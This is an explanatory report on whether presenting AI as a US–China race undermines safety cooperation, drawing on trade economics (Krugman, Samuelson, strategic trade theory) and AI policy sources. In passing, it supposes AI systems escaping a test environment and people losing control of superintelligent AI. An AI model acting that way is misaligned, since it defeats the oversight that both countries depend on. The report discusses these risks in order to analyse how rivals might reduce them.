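# Does casting AI as a competitiveness contest between nations erode safety cooperation?

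## What does it mean to call AI a race between nations?

On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked Donald Trump, the US president, whether the artificial intelligence industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China in developing AI and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). A day earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly agreed. Two weeks after his remarks, Trump had dinner with Amodei and still opposed a slowdown, arguing that strict regulation might let China overtake (Kitson, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*,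 2026).

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and American politicians and executives have for years described them as being in a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, already found this language spreading and weighed its risks. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as very capable people. Critics think such talk itself encourages governments and companies to skimp on precautions and makes the two countries less willing to cooperate against dangers that threaten both.

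In this report, *race frame* means presenting AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. In the mild version, two countries compete and it is better to be ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the industry's part in spreading the idea, describes a stronger version, in which the countries are locked in a race and China is such a threat to American democracy that America must win at all costs. Nearly everyone can accept the mild version, but only the strong one gives a reason to refuse a safety measure regardless of its merits.

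### Four contests under one word

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI it will fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Arbel and Tokson quote this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) as a rare case of agreement between the parties. The quote also shows that the word "race" can cover several contests. At least four need to be separated, because winning means something different in each.

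One race is for income and markets. According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, see the race mainly in these terms. Companies take customers from one another, but it is less clear whether countries do, since a country also gains from using good AI built abroad. Treating the two cases alike relies on the idea of *national competitiveness*, that a country's prosperity depends on outdoing other countries as a firm's depends on outdoing other firms. The economist Paul Krugman attacked this idea in the 1990s.

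Military power works differently, because an army is strong or weak only relative to other armies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the premise that states, with no central authority above them, look after their own security and try to preserve their relative power. Amodei's worry about China also belongs in this category. Chan distinguishes him from Altman and Zuckerberg because Amodei fears what an authoritarian government could do with advanced AI, including mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

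A race between nations can also be a contest for status. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes Trump's foreword to his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, where he wrote that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At an event that month he declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, according to Axios's *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). Only one country can hold first place, so a contest for status must have a loser, even if the loser grows richer and safer. The AI race is usually compared to the space race, but Arbel and Tokson object that the space race had a clear end, with a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none.

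The last contest is over standards, the shared technical rules that let products from different makers work together and that often determine whose products other countries buy. The White House says at the start of its Action Plan, in a passage quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and benefit economically and militarily. Both sides would be better off with one working standard than with two incompatible ones, but each wants its own to be chosen. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that much of the present competition is a platform race of this kind, in which several winners can coexist and success is measured by *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from those who first developed it to others.

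A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, condensed from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, describes five races. It says the United States may hold a narrow lead in the race to AGI but is in a less secure position in the other four, which include using AI in national security and in the economy. Chinese policy seems to follow a similar division. Brookings's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese officials, and Chinese industry as a whole, are more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and integration than in reaching AGI first.

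"Whoever wins AI wins" is literally true only if winning one contest settles all the others. The usual candidate for such a victory is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which some people expect to follow quickly after AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the belief that the first country to reach it could attain global dominance. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, calls the resulting outlook a "zero-sum, winner-takes-all paradigm" and says it has taken hold of policymakers and most think tanks in Washington. Without the belief that superintelligence could bring dominance, the slogan is a claim about four separate contests, and a person could accept it for military power but reject it for income.

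### When one side's gain is the other's loss

A situation is *zero-sum* when one side's gain equals the other's loss, and *positive-sum* when both can gain. Closely related is the distinction between *absolute gains*, what a state gains in itself, and *relative gains*, what it gains compared with a rival. A formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) helps to show how these ideas connect:

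U₁ = m₁ − ψm₂

U₁ is country 1's security, m₁ is the capability of its AI, and m₂ is the capability of its rival's AI. The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) measures how much the rival's capability reduces country 1's security. The rival's formula is the same, with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped.

Suppose that both countries improve their AI by 10 units. If ψ is 0, each is better off by 10, and only absolute gains matter. If ψ is 0.5, each is better off by 5. If ψ is 1, neither gains anything, because each side's progress cancels the other's. This case is zero-sum in the strict sense, since the two formulas add up to zero whatever the two levels are. If ψ is 2, both end up 10 units worse off than if neither had advanced.

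The paper presents its formula as an account of an AI arms race, but it assumes only that ψ is greater than zero. This is weaker than assuming a zero-sum contest. When ψ is between 0 and 1, a country loses something if its rival alone pulls ahead, but both gain if both advance. Much of the disagreement over the race frame is about the size of ψ, and there is no reason to expect the same value for every AI system. It should be high for a system that finds submarines and close to zero for one that finds new antibiotics.

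The formula also lacks a term for accidents, and accidents matter a great deal here. Some of the harm that AI does stays at home. The farmland, water and electricity that data centres use are a problem for the towns around them, and a government can deal with it without asking Beijing. Other harms cross borders. If a company in one country loses control of a very capable system, or if its model helps someone to make a new pathogen, people elsewhere suffer too, including people in the rival country. Call the expected size of such harm h, and subtract it from both countries' security:

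U₁ = m₁ − ψm₂ − h

Now the contest is no longer zero-sum even when ψ is exactly 1, because the two totals add up to −2h. Both countries can lose together, so each has a reason to want the other's systems to be safe. Rendall and colleagues make the same point without the algebra. They list three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may get there first, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from past arms races. In the third, no state wins, and none has an interest in its rival bringing it about.

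The size of h is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Trump's answer in Doonbeg implied a low figure. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and argued that winning would itself help address the risks.

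### What rivals could do together

*Safety cooperation* means joint action by rivals to lower AI risks. It can be very modest and need not involve trust or friendship. The forms below are ordered from least to most demanding, based on how much each side must reveal and how much freedom it gives up.

An incident channel is the least demanding form of safety cooperation. It is an agreed line that one government can use to tell the other, for example, that an AI system has escaped its test environment or that a strange cyberattack was not deliberate. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Each side gives up some secrecy about its own failures but accepts no other limits.

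Sharing safety research carries risks, because knowledge that makes AI safer may also make it more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) assesses each field by whether working on it together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two fields as possibly suitable: shared protocols, and mechanisms for verification, which let one party check what another is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, gives broader examples, including scientific collaboration on safety and joint demonstrations of misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A state can also share safety knowledge unilaterally. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about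 permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to misalignment in the same way.

With common tests, the two countries would evaluate their most capable models using the same methods and thresholds. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous and show each other some of what their models can do. They might also have to reveal some of what they know how to look for, which is awkward when the test concerns biological weapons or hacking.

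Agreed limits are the most demanding form of cooperation, and range from a ban on particular uses to a worldwide moratorium on developing the most advanced systems. Each side accepts a real constraint and needs to know that the other is keeping to it, so the agreement depends on how much monitoring governments will tolerate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on capability would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They have more hope for joint safety research, which could succeed where more ambitious schemes fail. The verification work that Siddiqui and colleagues favour would help with both joint research and limits, since rivals can study verification together now and any serious limit would need it.

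### The argument in four claims

Critics usually present the case against the race frame as a single argument, but it consists of four claims, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

1. The contest over AI is zero-sum.
2. Rivalry makes it rational for each side to cut safety.
3. Speaking of a race changes what people choose, over and above the effect of the rivalry itself.
4. The result is less safety cooperation.

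One of these claims can be true while another is false. Arbel and Tokson think the zero-sum claim is false but still think the race frame is dangerous. These views are consistent, because officials who wrongly believe in a zero-sum contest will behave much as they would in a real one. Defenders of racing tend to accept the zero-sum claim and conclude that speed is the responsible choice. The first two claims are also in some tension with the claim about speech. If the contest really were zero-sum and cutting safety really were rational, cooperation would be scarce whatever words anyone used, and the race frame would have little effect.

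That claim is also the hardest to test, because rivalry and talk of rivalry usually occur together. They did from the start. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. When a legislature drops a safety bill or a government turns down a joint test, the reason could be either the competition or the language.

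Race talk and actual rivalry probably also influence each other. Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. Each country's spending looks hostile to the other, which responds in kind, and the response is then taken as proof that the race was real. Scholars of international relations call this process a *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another and provoke a response that leaves both less safe. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes much the same argument, describing a cycle of secrecy and distrust. If this is right, researchers can't isolate the effect of race talk simply by controlling for the level of rivalry. Without that control, they would attribute effects of the rivalry to the talk, but with it they would miss whatever part of the rivalry the talk created.

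Speakers may also use the race frame to defend positions they would hold anyway. On 13 September, Trump gave reporters two reasons for his position, China and his disbelief in the warnings, and the second would have been enough. That weekend David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered the executives' calls for regulation by telling them that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He did not appeal to China in the remarks the Associated Press quoted. People who accept the frame can also draw different conclusions from it. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, accepted on television that America might end up in a race with China, but he called it dangerous and a reason for both countries to slow down together.

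The few cases in which race talk and actual rivalry don't go together are more useful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, points out that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and finds the stronger forms of the narrative almost only in the West. If he is right, China has plenty of rivalry but rather little race talk about superintelligence. The United States has at times shown the reverse. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, letting Nvidia's H200 go to China under certain conditions, while its leaders kept talking about a race. But two countries make a very small sample, and they differ in far more than their rhetoric. An experiment can reduce the problem of other differences by giving randomly chosen groups of people the same facts in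 different words. However, it measures what those people say they would support, which may differ considerably from what a president or a laboratory director does.

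## Do nations compete the way firms do?

In June 1993 Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, told European Community leaders in Copenhagen that unemployment was high because Europe lacked competitiveness with the United States and Japan, and that it should invest in infrastructure and high technology. Most economists who studied the problem instead blamed the taxes and regulations of Europe's welfare states, and the strain of holding European currencies together while Germany paid for reunification. The American trade economist Paul Krugman opened *Competitiveness* (1994) with Delors's speech because he thought it typical of a widespread mistake, treating nations as if they compete the way firms do. President Clinton had made the same mistake when he said each nation was "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace".

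Krugman's *Foreign Affairs* essay, subtitled "A Dangerous Obsession", is the best-known attack on the idea of national competitiveness. Of the four contests called the AI race, it bears most directly on the one for income and markets. A Chinese lead in AI should make Americans poorer if countries prosper and fail as firms do; otherwise, anyone who expects that result has to explain how it would happen.

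### Countries and companies

A company that cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders closes, so calling it uncompetitive means predicting that it will close unless it improves. Countries may be unhappy with their economic performance, but they do not go out of business, and no single test shows that they have failed. Krugman concluded that the word has no clear meaning when people apply it to nations. The trade balance is not a reliable test either. Mexico ran huge trade surpluses in the 1980s because it had to pay interest on its debts and foreign investors refused to lend it more money. After 1990 the investors came back and Mexico ran large deficits, but hardly anyone would say that it was highly competitive during its debt crisis and became less so when the crisis ended.

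Countries also have a different relationship with their rivals than firms do. Coca-Cola and Pepsi sell almost nothing to each other's workers, so one company's success tends to come at the other's expense. The big industrial countries make competing products too, but they are one another's main customers and suppliers. When Europe grows richer, it buys more from America and sells Americans better goods at lower prices. Exports were also a small part of the American economy, at 10 percent of value added (the value of what a country produces minus the inputs it uses up), while General Motors sold nearly everything it made to people who did not work there.

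Laura D'Andrea Tyson, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, defined competitiveness as the ability to produce goods and services that "meet the test of international competition" while citizens enjoy a standard of living that is "both rising and sustainable". Krugman argued that in a country that hardly trades, such as the United States in the 1950s, living standards would rise about as fast as output per hour, whatever happened abroad, so competitiveness would just be an odd name for productivity.

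Foreign rivals could matter more to a country that trades a lot, because they can affect its *terms of trade*, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output and exports 10. If foreign competition lowers its export prices by a tenth, those 10 units buy only 9 units of imports. The country produces as much as before, but its people can afford 99 units instead of 100. Real GNP measures the volume of goods and services a country produces. Command GNP measures what the country can buy with that output, valuing exports by the imports they pay for. If competition in world markets were making Americans poorer, command GNP should have grown markedly more slowly than real GNP.

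From 1959 to 1973, when few Americans worried about foreign competition, real GNP per hour of work grew 1.85 percent a year and command GNP per hour, which measures purchasing power, grew 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, when many did worry, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Krugman calculated that 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth came from slower growth in domestic productivity. Compounded, his figures imply that by 1990 worsening terms of trade had reduced Americans' purchasing power per hour by about 1.4 percent, while the productivity slowdown had left output per hour about 17 percent below its earlier trend. He found much the same pattern in Japan and the European Community.

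Krugman's comparison of real and command GNP shows that Americans did not lose much through the prices at which they traded, but it cannot show why productivity growth slowed. If a country loses an industry in which workers and engineers learn quickly, its productivity may grow more slowly for years, and the loss will appear in the statistics as a domestic problem. Several of Krugman's opponents believed something like this, and his comparison doesn't test it.

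### The appeal of the metaphor

Krugman thought many writers on competitiveness wanted to believe in it too much to check their arithmetic. One of his targets was Lester Thurow, an MIT economist whose best-seller *Head to Head* described "win-lose" competition between the leading economies. Thurow wrote that American real wages fell 6 percent under Presidents Reagan and Bush because trade deficits had forced a million workers out of manufacturing, where pay was 30 percent higher. Krugman doubted both numbers but accepted them for the sake of argument. A million workers were less than 1 percent of the American labour force, so a 30 percent pay cut for all of them would lower the average wage by less than 0.3 percent, about a twentieth of the fall Thurow wanted to explain.

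The metaphor is easy to grasp, so business people can feel comfortable that they already understand international trade. Krugman also thought it was exciting, and that a book about each economy succeeding or failing mostly by its own efforts would have sold far fewer copies than *Head to Head*. The metaphor also makes economic trouble look curable, because governments know few reliable ways to raise productivity but do know how to subsidise high technology and be tough on Japan. Delors could talk about competitiveness instead of the welfare state, and Clinton used the metaphor in 1993 to present tax increases and spending cuts as a patriotic duty.

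Krugman saw three dangers in believing that nations compete the way firms do. Governments might waste money, as when American research guidelines favoured projects that would help the country compete. Such projects tend to help manufacturers, although most Americans worked in services, where weak productivity had done the most to hold down living standards. Governments might also start a trade war, since a country that believes it is losing a contest for good jobs will be tempted to close its borders to imports. The third danger, which Krugman considered the most serious, was bad policy on matters far from trade. He cited President Clinton's choice of Ira Magaziner, a consultant who had written mostly about international competition, to lead health care reform.

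Krugman also warned economists who used this rhetoric though they knew better. Many wanted Americans to save more and improve their schools, and had learned that these proposals drew a larger audience when presented as ways to beat the Japanese. Krugman admitted that he had done this himself. *Stanford economist says competitiveness is a 'dangerous obsession'* (1994), an interview by O'Toole, includes his account of why he stopped. At a conference in Little Rock in December 1992, he realised that Clinton, an intelligent and widely read man, took the rhetoric for sophisticated economics. In his view, economists who had used a popular idea for good causes had lent it their credibility. Anyone who promotes a sensible domestic AI policy as a way to beat China runs a similar risk.

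This is an early version of the claim that talk of a race changes what people choose, and Krugman's evidence for it was thin. He described how such talk could mislead a government but found only a few cases in which it may have done so. In October 1994 the economist Benjamin Friedman reviewed Krugman's book *Peddling Prosperity* in The New York Review of Books. Friedman agreed that productivity mattered far more than trade but pointed out that most of the bad policies had not been adopted. Clinton had defied the opponents of a free trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, completed a round of world trade talks and cut the budget deficit, partly by warning about foreign competition. Krugman told O'Toole that most of the harm was "still potential".

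### When a rival's progress helps

Krugman's reply to the comparison with Coke and Pepsi relied on *comparative advantage*, the principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817. A country gains by making the things it is relatively best at and trading for the rest, even if its neighbour makes everything more efficiently. An example in Paul Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) shows how the principle works and the limits of the reassurance it offers. The example has two countries and two goods, which Samuelson only numbered but which are called machines and clothing here.

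The United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 machines or half a unit of clothing. A Chinese worker can make one-twentieth of a machine or one-fifth of a unit of clothing. Americans are more productive at both, by forty to one in machines but only two and a half to one in clothing. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Samuelson measured a country's real income by multiplying the quantities of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

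Without trade, each country puts half its workers on each good. America makes 100 machines and 25 units of clothing, so its income is √(100 × 25) = 50, or 0.5 per worker. China makes 25 machines and 100 units of clothing. Its income is also 50, but it has ten times as many workers, so each gets 0.05.

In America, the workers who make a unit of clothing could make 4 machines instead, while in China they could make only a quarter of a machine. So when the two countries trade, America makes only machines, 200 of them, and China makes only clothing, 200 units. They trade one machine for one unit of clothing, each country ends up with 100 of each, and both incomes double to 100.

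Then Chinese workers become four times as productive in clothing, the good China already exports. China now makes 800 units, and the price of clothing falls to a quarter of a machine. America still makes 200 machines, keeps 100 and trades the other 100 for 400 units of clothing. Its income rises to √(100 × 400) = 200. Americans produce no more than before, but each of them is twice as well off because clothing has become cheaper. China's income also doubles.

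### When a rival's progress hurts

Samuelson then returned to the free-trade case and supposed that China improved at making machines instead of clothing. Its output per worker rises from one-twentieth of a machine to four-fifths, still well below the American figure of 2. But making a unit of clothing now means giving up 4 machines in China, as it does in America. Neither country can gain by specialising, so trade stops, and America goes back to making 100 machines and 25 units of clothing for itself.

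| | US income per worker | Chinese income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade, and China improves in clothing | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Free trade, and China catches up in machines | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this example, China gains exactly as much from learning to make machines as from getting better at making clothing, but one improvement doubles American income and the other halves it. The effect on Americans depends on which good China gets better at, so they can't infer it from how fast China grows.

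Even the harmful case is not zero-sum, because America's total income falls from 100 to 50 while China's rises from 100 to 200. Further improvement in China could also reverse America's loss. Americans lost because the difference between the two countries that had made trade worthwhile disappeared. If China went on to make 3.2 machines per worker, more than America does, there would be a new difference. America would then specialise in clothing, and by the same arithmetic its income would return to 1.0 per worker.

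Samuelson said that an example in which all trade stops is extreme, so he added a milder one with a third good that both countries make at first. China doubles its productivity in that good and takes over all production of it. Trade increases and world income rises by about 19 percent, but the United States ends up 20.63 percent poorer. The economists Ralph Gomory and William Baumol had reached similar conclusions in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000) for industries in which costs fall as output grows, and Samuelson cited them in support.

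Samuelson's article caused a stir because of its author, a Nobel laureate aged 89, and because of its targets. In a *New York Times* report, *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy*, Lohr (2004) named Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati among the article's targets. Many readers took the article as a case for protection, which Samuelson had declined to make. He warned that a democracy that tries to defend itself against such losses may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". Tariffs would cost a country some of its remaining gains from trade, and lobbyists would have a large say in setting them.

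Krugman and Samuelson disagree less than they seem to. The harm in Samuelson's example comes through the terms of trade, whose effect Krugman had measured. Samuelson proved that the loss could be large, while Krugman found that it had been small between 1973 and 1990. Both results can be right, but they leave open whether the loss was larger in the decades after 1990, when China became a much bigger exporter than it had been in any year Krugman examined.

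### Boeing, Airbus and the prize for being first

In Ricardo's model, many firms compete and none earns unusual profits. But developing an airliner costs so much that the world market may support only one or two makers, and a maker that gets established can earn far more than the normal return on its capital. In the early 1980s James Brander and Barbara Spencer, economists at the University of British Columbia, asked whether a government could win such profits for its own firm. Their dictionary entry on the theory that grew out of this work, *strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008), describes its main idea as using trade policy to shift profits from foreign to domestic firms.

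*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) gives the standard illustration, which has just two firms. Boeing and Airbus must each decide whether to build a 150-seat airliner. All the customers live in other countries, so America and Europe can gain only profit.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

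Suppose Boeing has a head start and can commit first. It builds and earns 100, while Airbus stays out because it would lose 5 by following. Now suppose that before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would then make 5 with Boeing in the market and 110 without it, so it will build. Boeing would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out. The subsidy of 10 raises Airbus's profit from 0 to 110. After the cost of the subsidy, Europe is 100 better off, and America loses the 100 that Boeing would have earned. In this case nations do compete for income in a zero-sum contest, and the side that commits first wins.

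If Washington promises Boeing a subsidy of 10 at the same time, both firms build. Each makes 5 after its subsidy, each treasury has spent 10, and both countries are 5 worse off than if nobody had built anything. Foreign airlines gain because they get two suppliers. Spencer and Brander stress that intervention by several governments can lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Krugman thought that Europe's makers of telephone equipment had been in one. Each government bought from its own suppliers, and no supplier grew large enough to produce cheaply.

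The theory also strengthened an older argument about knowledge. Firms learn from one another by taking products apart or hiring one another's engineers, so an industry may be worth more to a country than its profits suggest. This sets countries' interests against each other only when the knowledge stays within one country. A firm can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one, but knowledge that people share by talking in person is harder to get from abroad. Krugman supposed that this explained Silicon Valley. If the world has room for only one Silicon Valley, other countries have to go without one.

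Economists who worked on the theory were wary of it from the start. Nasar (1985), in the *Fortune* report *New Case For Protectionism*, noted that Brander and Spencer warned that protection was risky. Nasar also reported a joke among economists that the right answer to foreign export subsidies was a thank-you note, since foreign taxpayers were making gifts to American consumers. That reasoning doesn't apply in Krugman's example, where Americans buy no aircraft, but it applies to most real goods.

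Krugman listed other difficulties in 1987. A government seldom knows the payoffs. In some models the right policy is a subsidy if firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but a tax if they compete on price. If the market has room for four or five firms instead of one, newcomers will compete the profits away and foreign customers will get the subsidy as lower prices. An industry that a government favours also takes engineers and capital from other industries that might have made better use of them.

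### Krugman's critics

*Foreign Affairs* printed several replies to Krugman in 1994, and the Council on Foreign Relations collected the exchange in a reader, also called *Competitiveness* (1994). Thurow's reply, "Microchips, Not Potato Chips", took its title from the view that it matters what a country makes. The case for that view is better than Thurow's arithmetic about wages. Skills build on earlier skills. America had aircraft engineers because it had an aircraft industry, which existed largely because of military orders during the Second World War and the early Cold War. If only a few countries will have successful computer industries in 2020, Friedman asked in *The New York Review of Books*, what should the United States do now to be one of them? Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade official who also replied to Krugman, concluded that government should back such industries.

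Stephen Cohen, a Berkeley political economist, defended competitiveness as a judgement based on many indicators, none sufficient alone. *Global Competition: The New Reality*, a 1980s report by a US presidential commission, had taken this approach. It identified five trends that pointed to decline, including stagnant real wages and productivity growth only a fifth as fast as Japan's. Stagnant wages are bad for any country, but Japan's faster growth is bad for Americans only if it comes at their expense, which is the point in dispute. An index that combines the two can therefore fall even when nobody at home has lost anything.

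Friedman had a different reservation, that relative growth matters to anyone who cares about America's ability to lead in world affairs, because poor countries do not lead. Krugman had already conceded that countries are always rivals for status and power, and insisted only that a loss of status is not a loss of income. That concession matters a lot for AI, because many people who speak of an AI race have military power in mind.

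Krugman (1996) returned to the dispute in *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, describing four stock characters. The Mercantilist believes that countries compete as companies do and that the purpose of trade is to export. The Classicist understands Ricardo and believes nearly the reverse, that a country exports in order to import. The Strategist knows about Silicon Valley and the aircraft example and wants government to act on them. The Realist knows about them too, but has examined the likely gains from such action and found them small. Krugman had helped create the theory that Strategists rely on, but counted himself a Realist.

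Krugman supported the Realist's position with a calculation. American officials hoped that fully opening Japan's market would increase American sales there by $20 billion a year, much of it in high-technology products. At about $80,000 of value added per worker, those sales would support 250,000 jobs. Most of the people who filled them would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so the country would gain only the extra pay in high technology, about $6,000 per worker. That adds up to $1.5 billion, or 0.025 percent of GDP, and he thought even that estimate was wildly optimistic.

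The case of memory chips made Krugman doubt that governments could identify the right industries. Around 1989 most commentators believed that firms had to make memory chips to stay at the front of the semiconductor industry, and that fewer firms would be able to make each new generation of chips. They therefore expected Japan, which dominated memory, to soon dominate the whole industry. By 1996 American firms had widened their lead in specialised chips without relying on the memory market, and Japanese producers faced new competitors from elsewhere in Asia and from American firms that had returned. Krugman also worried that Mercantilists welcome Strategists because the Strategists' theory makes an old prejudice look learned, and that Mercantilists have no interest in the theory's conditions.

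The calculation about Japan covers wages in a single year. It leaves out the effects the Strategists cared about most, which are knowledge that spreads to other industries and advantages that build up over decades. Krugman answered that nobody had measured these effects well enough to act on them. That is a good reason for caution with subsidies, but it doesn't show that the effects are small.

Colin Hay (2012), in *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, argued that policy-makers had never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed, and that its link to protectionism was weaker than he feared. In Hay's view, Krugman had in mind markets where customers care mainly about price and firms win by cutting costs. Hay thought the harmful obsession was with costs in particular, and that a country could pursue competitiveness by other means. If he is right, whether the word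 does harm depends on which policies people attach to it, which would make its effects harder to predict than Krugman supposed.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued far more bluntly in *Krugman Flat Wrong that Competitiveness is a Myth* (2011) that companies now choose among countries when they decide where to put laboratories and factories, and that governments compete for them with taxes, research funding, skilled workers and immigration rules. Countries do compete in this way, and the comparison with Coke and Pepsi partly fits, since a laboratory that goes to Singapore does not go to Boston. But the number of laboratories in the world is not fixed, and people in Boston may well buy drugs discovered in Singapore. Much of what ITIF listed as evidence of decline, including poor mathematics scores and a backlog of a million patent applications,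 would also be worth fixing in a country with no rivals.

Both sides' arguments, taken with Samuelson's example, suggest that another country's gain is one's own loss under any of these conditions:

- The other country gets better at making what one's own country exports, and so pushes down the price of those exports relative to imports. Progress in goods that one's own country imports has the opposite effect.
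- The industry has room for very few firms, they earn unusually high profits, and newcomers cannot compete those profits away. Whether AI markets look like this is a matter of evidence.
- The knowledge that an industry generates stays in the country that hosts it, and the world has room for only one or a few such centres.
- Two countries want the same laboratory or factory, and the one that misses out gets little benefit from what it produces elsewhere.
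- People want the lead for its own sake or for the power it gives, so that a country can lose while its income rises.

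## Is the economic contest over AI zero-sum?

American companies sell AI around the world, and Chinese companies are getting better at making it. In Samuelson's example, this kind of foreign progress harms a country by lowering the price of something it exports. But Americans also buy AI from American companies, and they gain as buyers when the price falls.

Suppose American companies sell AI services worth $300 billion a year at home and $100 billion abroad, and Chinese competition forces them to cut every price by a fifth. They lose $60 billion at home, which their American customers save, and $20 billion abroad, which foreign customers save. The country as a whole is $20 billion poorer, about 0.07 percent of an economy of $30 trillion. The loss would be a little smaller in practice, because Americans will use more AI once it is cheaper. The size of the loss depends on how much AI the country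 sells abroad, not on the total size of its AI industry.

### Selling AI and using it

OpenAI took in about $13 billion from customers worldwide in 2025, less than 0.05 percent of American GDP. Its sales and those of its rivals have grown fast since, and American chip designers sell far more. But foreign sales make the country richer only by the amount they earn beyond what the same engineers and capital would otherwise have produced, as Krugman pointed out about the Japanese market.

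Estimates of the gains from using AI are much larger. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in September 2025 that generative AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, which is $450 billion a year in an economy of today's size. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the more sceptical forecasters, had put the gain at around 1 percent over ten years. On either forecast, selling AI abroad would have to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year in extra profit to matter as much to Americans as using it. Both forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2026, which has probably made AI more valuable to both foreign and American buyers.

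Users also seem to keep most of the value. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, based on surveys of how much people would have to be paid to give it up. The leading companies' American revenue from it that year was about $7 billion. The estimate is rough because people find it hard to put a price on something they use for free, but it would have to be more than ten times too high for sellers to have gained as much as users.

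A country can collect much of this benefit from models built abroad. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. If all the tasks originally cost the same, a firm that moved three quarters of them to Chinese models would cut its bill by 60 percent. Airbnb already relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to Kyle Chan's congressional testimony, published by Brookings.

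A foreign supplier can also refuse to sell. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) points out that OpenAI has excluded users in China. Fear of being cut off is a good reason for a country to want its own AI companies, whatever they earn from exports. This reason is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the maker cannot take them back.

### How long a lead lasts

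If a lead brings high profits, its value depends on how long rivals take to catch up. According to the 2025 AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model shrank from about nine percent to about two percent in thirteen months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, used these figures to argue that an advantage lasting months cannot justify giving up safety rules permanently. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed".

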